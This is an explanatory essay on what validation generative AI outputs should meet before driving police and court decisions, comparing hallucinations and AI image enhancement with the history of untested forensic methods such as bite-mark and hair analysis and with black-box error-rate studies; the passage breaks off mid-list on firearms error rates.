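# What validation standard generative model outputs should meet before they drive high-stakes decisions

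## How forensic science found that accepted methods had not been tested

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video using patterns learned from training data. Police officers, lawyers and court staff use them to transcribe recordings, summarise case files, draft reports and sharpen poor photographs. The results seem right even when they are inaccurate. Some contain hallucinations, which are content presented as fact with no basis in the input or in reality. A hallucination can be as small as one invented date, quotation or facial feature.

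Suppose an investigator has a muffled telephone recording and a model's clean, complete transcript of it, which includes a street name. The investigator must decide whether to send officers to that street or ask a judge for a warrant. Rereading the transcript will not show whether the street name is right, because a wrong name would read just as well. Validation would help, meaning objective evidence that a method meets stated requirements for a stated use. Here the use might be transcribing telephone speech over background noise, and the requirement might be a limit on how often the system writes down words that nobody spoke.

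Forensic science went without that kind of evidence for decades, and courts convicted people on the results.

### Experience and precedent in place of tests

In much forensic work, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene (a hair, a fingerprint, a scratched bullet, a bruise that may be a bite) with a sample from a suspect and judges whether the two are similar enough to have come from the same source. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), called these feature-comparison methods. Many began as rough aids to detectives. The report found that, apart from the simpler kinds of DNA analysis, people had mostly assumed the methods were valid without ever establishing it.

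Forensic examiners relied on training and experience instead of testing their methods. For example, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners lets an examiner declare that two toolmarks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement". It defines sufficient agreement as a likeness so close that the examiner considers it a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI Laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty an examiner has once the agreement is sufficient, which left the definition circular.

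Long experience with a method can't establish its error rate. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. The figure includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In casework, the right answer is rarely known independently, so an examiner who wrongly declares a match usually never finds out and can't learn from the mistake.

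Once some courts had admitted a method, others followed. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) found that, in reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts, and appeal courts routinely upheld their decisions. It acknowledged that reported opinions are an incomplete sample. Courts were more willing to question scientific evidence in civil cases, where both sides can more often afford experts. The report also cited *United States v. Crisp*, a 2003 appeal in which the judges said that more research on fingerprints would be welcome, but that excluding the evidence until it arrived would "make the best the enemy of the good".

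Some courts reasoned that admitting a comparison did no harm, since jurors could look at the two samples and decide for themselves. John Potter, a federal judge in an early DNA case, had already explained that jurors who see two matching patterns, but don't know how often such patterns occur, cannot tell whether the match is as ordinary as two eyes in a portrait or as distinctive as the Mona Lisa.

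### What DNA analysis revealed

DNA analysis exposed weaknesses in older forensic methods, but it was also brought into court too early. Its first users in the late 1980s had no validated rule for deciding when two DNA patterns matched, and no sound way to estimate how often a match would occur by chance. People still called it infallible. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York murder case, the hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence lasted 15 weeks. By the end, the independent experts for both sides agreed that the evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists, including many who used the same techniques outside forensic work, then developed reliable procedures.

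Reliable DNA tests let investigators check examiners' conclusions about hairs or teeth against a correct answer for the first time. By 2016, re-examination of old cases had exonerated 342 defendants, 20 of whom had been on death row. PCAST reported that roughly half of these convictions relied in part on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy.

Researchers began to test the accepted methods. In 2002, FBI scientists sequenced DNA from the hairs in 170 comparisons from real cases. Examiners had judged the hairs microscopically consistent in 80 of the comparisons, but in 11 percent of those 80 the hairs came from different people. An earlier study had put the false positive rate, the share of comparisons between different people's hairs that are wrongly reported as matches, at about 1 in 40,000. The 11 percent is instead a share of reported matches, but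 that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The result does not show that the examiners were careless, because hairs from two people can look alike under a microscope.

Bullet lead analysis failed in a different way, by drawing a conclusion that nobody had checked from an accurate measurement. From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI measured the elements in bullets to link a bullet at a crime scene with a suspect's box of ammunition. A National Research Council committee reported in 2004 that the chemistry was reliable but the inference was unsupported, because one batch of indistinguishable lead might yield anywhere from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets.

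### The 2009 report and the hair review

Congress had meanwhile asked for a study of the whole field, which became the 2009 report of the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that conducts studies. Its central finding was that nobody had rigorously shown that any method except nuclear DNA analysis could connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The National Academy of Sciences committee decided early on that it could not evaluate each discipline in detail, and it did not conclude that the other methods were worthless. It noted that fingerprint analysis had more research and better protocols than bite mark analysis. It also distinguished between describing a person and identifying one, since microscopic study of a hair may give reliable information about some characteristics of the person it came from without establishing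 who that person was.

The committee doubted that judges could fix the problem of untested methods until someone had done the research. Judges generally lack scientific training and decide such questions alone and quickly, and appeal courts defer to them.

A review of FBI hair comparison cases then showed how often examiners' testimony had gone beyond the evidence. After DNA cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict, the Department of Justice and the FBI agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The government identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000. The FBI had reviewed about 500 of them by March 2015, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). In 268 of the reviewed cases, examiners had given trial testimony that incriminated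 the defendant, and 257 of those transcripts (96 percent) contained erroneous statements. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed.

The reviewers counted testimony as "erroneous" if the examiner tied a hair to one person and no one else, attached a probability to the match without any basis for one, or cited their own tally of past successes as support. The 96 percent therefore measures overstatement, not how many hairs were wrongly matched or how many defendants were innocent. The damage probably reached beyond the FBI's own cases, because over 25 years the bureau had taught several hundred state and local examiners in courses that included some of the same language.

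### Bite marks under test

Bite-mark analysis fared worst. It assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences accurately. The examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite, then compares it with a mould of the suspect's teeth. No standard specifies how similar the two must be to count as a match.

The first premise seemed to have mathematical support. In 1984 Rawson and colleagues took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax and calculated that the chance of two people sharing all of them was less than one in six trillion. They assumed without evidence that the measurements were independent, and they didn't compare the bites with each other to see whether any matched. Bush and colleagues later compared scans of 344 sets of teeth and found 32 matches across five teeth, although the older model put the chance of finding even one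 at less than one in a million.

The second premise, that skin reliably records the pattern of the teeth, also failed when tested. Experiments on live pigs and human cadavers showed that skin stretches so much, and so unpredictably, that the same teeth leave different marks from one bite to the next. In a real assault, the victim is usually struggling, which can distort the marks further.

Forensic dentists disagreed about basic questions when they examined possible bite marks. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies them, showed 100 photographs of injuries to certified analysts, 38 of whom finished the exercise. Those 38 agreed unanimously on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion in only 4 of the 100 cases. In a smaller Australian study of 15 dentists and six images, those with more than 20 years of experience tended to disagree most about whether a mark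 came from human teeth. This is weak evidence that experience makes examiners' judgments worse, but it counts against the claim that experience makes the method reliable.

A few researchers measured accuracy directly, using bites whose source they knew. In 1975 two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pig skin to the volunteers who had made them. They got 28 percent wrong when the photographs were taken immediately, 65 percent after an hour and 84 percent after a day. In two later studies, certified examiners named the wrong source about one time in six. The studies were small, and PCAST judged that none met the standard for a proper validation study. But the most common flaw in their design would tend to make the examiners look more accurate than they were. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed that a qualified expert would name the wrong source about once in a million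 comparisons.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, later did its own review. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) found a lack of support for both premises and for a third, that analysts can accurately capture and interpret the identifying features. Forensic Resources, a legal reference site, quotes all three. Soon afterwards, the national body that develops forensic standards barred its dental subcommittee from writing any standards on recognising or comparing bite marks, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, 2023).

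Old convictions have taken much longer to undo. In June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision to throw out the 1998 murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had spent most of the years since on death row. ProPublica reported that a video of the bite-mark examination, which jurors never saw, shows the dentist grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body, seemingly making marks where there had been none. The dentist has called this a "direct comparison" technique. Prosecutors still say Duncan is guilty and argued that they could prove it without the bite marks.

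### Two kinds of validity

PCAST's most useful contribution was to separate foundational validity from validity as applied, which courts had tended to treat as one question. Foundational validity requires empirical studies showing that a method is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a particular case has shown, under test, an ability to use the method reliably, did so in that case, kept notes that others can inspect, and claims no more for the result than the studies support.

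A foundationally valid method can still be applied incorrectly. DNA analysis of a sample from one person is foundationally valid, but a laboratory can mix up two tubes. A method may also be valid only for some samples. PCAST accepted certain computer programs for analyzing mixtures of DNA from up to three people, provided that the smallest share was at least a fifth of the DNA. It asked for more evidence beyond those limits.

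Two bite-mark cases show why it matters to establish that a method works before asking whether an examiner applied it well. In June 2026 an Oregon court vacated Robert Lyons's conviction for a 1989 murder under a new state law that lists bite-mark analysis as a discredited science (Bowers, 2026, *Forensics*). OPB's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (2026) recounts that the police could not get their usual specialist and turned to a detective's own dentist, who had no training in the field, according to Lyons's lawyers. A better-qualified witness did not prevent a wrongful conviction in Wisconsin. At Robert Stinson's trial there, the prosecution called one of the best-qualified in the country: Rawson, lead author of the 1984 paper and chairman of the profession's committee on bite-mark standards. He called the evidence "overwhelming" and testified that his colleague's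 methods met those standards. DNA from the victim's sweater later excluded Stinson, according to the Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023), and he left prison in 2009.

This is why PCAST held that experience, professional confidence, certification and long use cannot replace measured accuracy. It did not reject expert judgment on every question. A surgeon may draw on experience to say whether a colleague acted appropriately in the operating theatre, but an examiner can learn how often two different sources produce matching features only by counting.

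The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama objecting to the logic of PCAST's report. Some forensic practitioners argued that nobody can know the error rate in a particular case, so a general figure is of little use to a jury. PCAST replied that doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though no patient is exactly average. That reply is sound, but an average can still mislead when the case at hand is harder than the cases tested, so PCAST also wanted examiners to show that the test samples resembled the evidence.

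Generative models resemble these methods in several ways. Their output is persuasive, organisations use them before testing them on the task in question, and a person reading a transcript cannot see which words are wrong, just as a juror could not see how common a hair was. The analogy is weaker in other respects. Bite-mark comparison changed little over decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, and an error rate measured on the old version may not hold for the new one. Testing a model also takes much less effort. Instead of recruiting 38 busy dentists, a tester can run the model overnight on thousands of recordings that already have accurate transcripts. Some outputs can also be checked directly. The investigator with the muffled call can listen again for the street name, and a lawyer can look up a cited judgment, while Stinson had to wait for DNA testing. There is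 usually no such check for a face that a model has sharpened from a few blurred pixels, so the forensic precedent applies most strongly to that kind of output.

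## Why a plausible output is not evidence of an accurate one

A language model would produce the street name in the investigator's transcript by much the same process whether or not the caller had said it. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the input and the text so far. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, a developer adjusts the model until its probabilities match the patterns in an enormous collection of text.

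Suppose the transcript has reached the words "he lives on". A street name is likely to come next, because in written English one usually does, and a note such as "inaudible" is rare. If the recording is clear, one name gets nearly all the probability. But if a passing lorry drowns out the name, the probability spreads over many plausible names, and the program still picks one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots also each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, along with a university and a year, and none got the title or the year right.

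Plausible but false details can get past professional readers. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings and a reference to a case that apparently never existed. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) cites the episode as an example of what happens when systems favour fluent language over accuracy.

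### How training leads to false details

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests score highly.

Their argument about pretraining starts with a task that seems easier than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, set at one divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's mistakes on this test set a minimum for the errors it will generate:

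generated error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and E is the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that falls among accepted statements and the share of the training text that does.

The proof covers two ways a model can misjudge a statement, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. A model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above the cut-off, so it also generates the error at least that often. If the model instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is close to zero, then about a tenth of what it generates also consists of statements it rejects. Very little of that tenth can be valid, because each valid statement in it has a tiny probability and there are few valid statements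 compared with errors, so the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its training score. V/E is also small whenever a question has many wrong answers. For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one.

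The error rate depends on which statements a model cannot classify. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss Einstein's, which appears often, but it may well miss one that appeared in a single obituary. Most of the names, addresses and dates in a criminal case are arbitrary in this way, and many were never in the training text.

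Other errors have causes that a better model can remove. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word letter by letter in its reasoning before it answers, and gets the count right. But reasoning can't recover a street name that the recording doesn't contain.

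Gultekin-Várkonyi thinks an architecture that predicts tokens will necessarily fabricate. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because their proof does not depend on models predicting one word at a time. They also point out that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It is therefore important to ask why developers' refinements have not taught models to say "I don't know" more often.

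### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

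Their remedy is to state a confidence target in the instructions. If the target is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, so abstaining is better. If the chance is 95 percent, the expected score is +0.5, so answering is better. They want these penalties in the main tests because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

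*Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which produced the result about facts seen once, treats a statement as true only if it appears in the source. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates errors from valid statements directly, but it assumes that all the training text is correct. The theory therefore explains why false details arise but does not give an error rate for any particular product.

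The remedy depends on models following the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which covers openly available models, notes that a model may decline some questions without keeping to the confidence threshold in its instructions. In a small test of older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructing GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was lacking cut its hallucination rate to zero on 50 items, but the model also declined 10 percent of the questions it could have answered.

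### Hallucination rates in 2026

Models have improved a great deal at answering factual questions since Kalai and colleagues wrote their paper. The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark in response to it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 difficult questions, which have short, exact answers and cover 42 topics in fields that include law and health. The models get no documents or search tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades the replies.

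The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including refusals. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so about half of its replies were wrong.

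In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed benchmark questions that had become too easy. On the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12 percent of its replies were wrong. On the previous set, *AA-Omniscience* showed the model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, at 67 percent correct and a net score of 43, or about 24 percent wrong.

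Fable 5.2's results also show how much the hallucination rate depends on its definition. The model failed to give a fully correct answer to about 21 percent of the questions, and more than half of those replies were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8 percent. But a model that could not answer any question correctly would also have a rate of 4 percent if it declined 96 questions out of 100 and answered the other four wrongly. An investigator therefore can't read "4 percent" as the chance that an answer is false.

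A transcript or a case summary calls for a different test, because the model is given the source. The company Vectara has models summarise documents and measures how often the summaries contain unsupported claims. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a secondary compilation from May, gives rates of 5.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest rate of the three but the second-best net score in the compilation's closed-book results. CodingFleet also reports that reasoning modes made hallucination two to three times as common, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Both may be right about the tasks they describe.

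Results for one model differ just as widely across tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 76 percent on factual questions without search, 84 percent with search and 46 percent on questions about images. Testing conditions can also raise a score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published the highest score the model achieved at any effort setting. A police force that runs the model at a cheaper setting may get worse results. None of these general tests measures how accurately a model transcribes a muffled call or drafts a police report, so those tasks need their own error rates.

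### What an enhancer adds to a blurred image

Blurring mixes the light from neighbouring points, and a low-resolution camera records only a few values for a large patch of the scene. Different faces or number plates can therefore produce the same blurred image. An AI enhancer has learned from many photographs what sharp pictures look like, and it produces one that fits the blurred image without access to the details the camera didn't record.

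Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish two ways of judging a restored image. Distortion is the difference between the restored image and the true original. Perceptual quality is how much the restored image looks like a real photograph, whether or not it resembles the original. They measure it by how often the best possible observer could tell restored images from real ones, and it is perfect if that observer can do no better than chance. A program could achieve this by ignoring the blurred image and returning a random photograph of something else.

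Blau and Michaeli proved that accuracy and realism conflict whenever the original image cannot be recovered exactly. Beyond a certain point, an algorithm can make its images more realistic only by making them differ more from the originals on average. This holds for every measure of that difference, or distortion. When they compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, none had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality.

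For one common measure, mean squared error, they calculated the price of realism. Let X be the true original and Y the blurred image. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by how probable each is given Y. Call it M. This average usually looks blurry, because it blends many sharp pictures. Let S be a realistic alternative, a single sharp picture drawn at random from the possible originals with those same probabilities. Its error is

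E[(X − S)²] = E[(X − M)²] + E[(S − M)²] − 2E[(X − M)(S − M)]

where E means the average over many cases. The last term is zero, because S and X are independent once Y is known and both average out to M. The first two terms on the right are equal, because S has the same distribution as X. So the error of the realistic picture is 2E[(X − M)²], exactly twice that of the blurred average. A cleverer algorithm can sometimes be perfectly realistic at a lower cost, so a factor of two is the most that realism need cost, and an enhancer with a poor grasp of the probabilities can do worse.

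Suppose an investigator is trying to read a number plate, and one smudged digit could be a 3, with probability 0.6, or an 8, with probability 0.4.

- An enhancer that always shows the likelier digit, 3, is wrong 40 percent of the time.
- An enhancer that draws a sharp digit at random with those probabilities is right when the drawn digit and the true one are both 3 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both 8 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). It is right 52 percent of the time and wrong 48 percent.
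- A weighted average of the two digits is a blur that commits to neither. If 3 counts as 0 and 8 counts as 1, the average is 0.4 and its mean squared error is 0.24. The random draw has a mean squared error of 0.48, which is twice as much.

The blurred image is useless for reading the plate, but a viewer can see that the character is uncertain. The sharp 8 looks as certain as the sharp 3, although it is right only 40 percent of the time. If all seven characters were independently this uncertain, random draws would produce an entirely correct plate about once in a hundred attempts.

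Always choosing the most probable picture can also produce errors, as Blau and Michaeli showed with handwritten digits. Their collection held 54,000 different digit images and 5,400 copies of a blank one. They added noise to the images and then picked the most probable original for each. The blank image had a prior probability of 1 in 11, against 1 in 59,400 for any particular digit image, so as the noise increased, more digits came back as blanks. An enhancer's output likewise depends on both the photograph and what was common in its training pictures, and the training pictures matter more when the photograph shows less.

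The same tradeoff affects compressed images. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended it to include the amount of data available to reconstruct a picture. Generative compression could therefore add invented detail before anyone runs an enhancer. Courts have begun to deal with the problem. In 2024, a Washington State judge refused to admit AI-enhanced video in the Puloka murder case.

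### Whether people can spot the difference

Plausible images would be less dangerous if people could tell which ones a model had generated. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether they can, using the kind of images that appear in civil disputes, such as photographs of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged ten real and ten synthetic images, and four AI models judged the whole collection.

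The participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, leaving aside the few answers of "unsure". Their success depended heavily on which program had made the image:

| Image generator | Synthetic images that people detected | Synthetic images that AI models detected (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
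| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Participants did slightly better than chance on the last two generators, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance. Participants called 35.8 percent of the real photographs synthetic, and a somewhat larger share of the fakes. They were still far from reliable, and their suspicion led them to reject 51.3 percent of the real receipts. The AI models never mistook a real photograph for a synthetic one, but they accepted most of the synthetic images as real, and their stated confidence was higher when they were more often wrong. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. Taking longer did not help them, since the slowest answers were among the least accurate.

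The participants knew that some images might be synthetic, which a busy insurance clerk may not consider. But they could not zoom in or ask where an image came from.

Every synthetic image in the experiment was entirely artificial, and participants only had to judge each image as a whole, so the results don't measure how well people spot a fabricated detail in a real photograph. In an enhanced photograph of a street, everything may be genuine except one digit on a car's license plate. This may well be harder to notice, because most of the picture gives no cause for suspicion. Unlike the participants, an investigator who has the original can compare the two versions. The comparison would show that the enhancer had turned a smudge into an 8, but not whether the car's plate had an 8 on it.

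### How generated output differs from a fingerprint conclusion

A fingerprint examiner normally chooses from a short list of conclusions: the prints come from the same source, they come from different sources, or the comparison is inconclusive. A tester who knows the right answer can mark the conclusion right or wrong. A generated case summary has no fixed list of conclusions and may contain dozens of claims, each true or false on its own. The model may also add a claim on a subject nobody asked about. For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they accept that the number of falsehoods matters.

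A model can also give different answers to the same input, as it did with Kalai's birthday. Human examiners are not perfectly consistent either, but generative systems often pick tokens partly at random by design. Average scores can hide this variation. When Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on a sample of models, the net scores hardly changed, but the answer to a particular question could still have differed on each run. Sampling several answers to the same input and comparing them can help check a single output.

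The wording of the request is also part of the method being validated. Instructing GPT-4o to abstain changed how often it answered without evidence and how often it refused good questions. A police force that validates a transcription tool with one set of instructions has not validated the same software with a different set.

Finally, users may not notice when a developer replaces a model, because the product's name can stay the same. The new model may make more errors even if it is better in other ways. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The named model also may not be the one that answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 handed off about 8 percent of the tasks in one set of tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and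 Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable's score. A laboratory that wants to rely on a measured error rate therefore has to record which model produced each output, with which settings and instructions.

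## How error rates are measured in forensic comparison

Researchers can measure how often a fingerprint examiner is wrong even if she can't explain exactly how she decides that two prints match. In a black-box study, researchers who know which pairs of samples come from the same source give examiners many pairs to compare and score only their conclusions. Researchers can use the same method to test a generative model that transcribes speech, by giving it recordings whose words are known and counting its mistakes.

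PCAST held that only black-box studies can establish the foundational validity of a method that depends on human judgment. These studies measure both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is the share of same-source pairs that examiners wrongly rule out. Neither rate means much alone, because an examiner who never declared a match would have a false positive rate of zero.

### What a sound test requires

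To measure error rates, researchers must know the correct answers independently of the examiners. They rarely know them in casework, so the FBI's claim of one error in 11 million fingerprint identifications was weak evidence of how often examiners err.

The test samples must also resemble the evidence in real cases. An error rate for clean, complete fingerprints is weak evidence of the error rate for smudged partial ones, just as a transcription tool that works on studio speech may fail on a muffled call. The task must be realistic too. Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, and many early studies used a "closed set", in which the gun that fired each questioned item was always among the candidates. An examiner could get a perfect score by picking the closest match. In four such studies, examiners gave 10,230 answers, of which two were wrong and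 23 inconclusive. A Miami-Dade study left out the right gun for two of its 15 questioned bullets. In 330 answers about those two, examiners made four false identifications and called 138 comparisons inconclusive.

A study needs enough examiners and samples that one unusually good or bad examiner can't decide the result. The examiners must not know the answers, and neither must anyone they deal with during the test, because a careless remark could give an answer away.

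Researchers should set their plan in advance so that they can't discard unfavorable results later. The Miami-Dade police department's fingerprint study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (2014), recorded 42 false identifications. The researchers suspected that 35 were clerical errors but couldn't be certain. Excluding those 35 would have cut the false positive rate from 4.2 percent to 0.7 percent. PCAST objected to removing errors after the fact, and a clerical error in a real case could incriminate someone just as easily as a misjudged print.

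PCAST also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the studies. An organisation that sells or relies on a method has reasons to choose easy samples and count results favourably. Open data let other scientists catch such choices, and replication by separate groups shows whether a result depended on one set of samples or examiners. By this standard, a developer's accuracy figures for its own transcription product would not be enough, even if it ran the test carefully.

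### The fingerprint studies

After the FBI misidentified a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings, a committee reviewing the mistake recommended testing examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) reported the results of such a test in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. Each of 169 working examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Every pair consisted of a latent print, the kind that people leave unintentionally at crime scenes, and a print taken from a known person. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different people in 224. To make the pairs from different people difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones.

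The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 different-source comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Their false negative rate was 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of them wrongly excluded a true source at least once. Yet 65 percent had said they were unaware of ever making such a mistake since their training.

An average error rate can hide differences between surfaces. Four of the five latent prints that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal, although only 18 percent of the different-source latent prints in the test did. The examiners mostly did not recognise the risk, rating only two of the six comparisons involved as difficult. Five prints are too few to establish how risky that surface is, but they are a good reason to report results separately for different kinds of evidence.

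PCAST left out 455 inconclusive answers from the 2011 study and recalculated its false positive rate as 6 in 3,628, or 0.17 percent. The upper confidence bound, the highest rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence, was 1 in 306. For the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, the bound was 1 in 18. PCAST wanted jurors to hear both bounds. The Miami-Dade study's different-source pairs should have been easier to exclude, because they were not chosen by searching a large database for similar prints. PCAST also criticised the FBI's involvement in the 2011 study because the agency had a stake in the result.

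The newest large fingerprint study found a similarly low false positive rate. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners with pairs drawn from a newer and larger FBI database. On different-source pairs, 0.2 percent of responses were false identifications, 69.8 percent were correct exclusions, 12.9 percent were inconclusive, and 17.2 percent were judgments that the latent print was unusable. On same-source pairs, 4.2 percent were wrong exclusions. The researchers found no increase in false identifications, even though a larger database can turn up more closely similar prints from different people.

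One participant made most of those false identifications, and without that person the rate would fall by more than half. In their guide to the study's public data, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) count 11,394 responses on different-source pairs, so 0.2 percent is only about 20 errors. They also note that one participant registered twice and that a file-naming error put one latent print in the wrong kind of pair. These mistakes barely affect the result, but outsiders could not judge that without the data.

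In both studies, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion would probably catch most of them. Wrong exclusions are harder to catch. If examiners' mistakes were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same true source in about 0.56 percent of comparisons (7.5 percent of 7.5 percent). Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85 percent, because some pairs mislead many examiners. The Justice Department had suggested to PCAST that multiplying error rates would give the rate after a second check, but PCAST replied that only testing could establish that rate. A second transcription model may likewise get the same noisy words wrong as the first.

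### Three error rates from one firearms study

The Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory with no ties to law enforcement, ran the only firearms study that PCAST considered properly designed. It sent 218 examiners cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of the same model. Each examiner received 15 separate problems and did not know that ten of them involved different guns.

The examiners completed 2,178 different-source comparisons. They correctly eliminated the gun in 1,421, called 735 inconclusive and made 22 false identifications. The false positive rate depends on what happens to the 735:

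- If they count as correct, the rate is 22/2,178, or 1.0 percent.
- If the researchers drop them, it is 22/1,443, or 1.5 percent.
- If they count as errors, it is 757/2,178, or about 35 percent.

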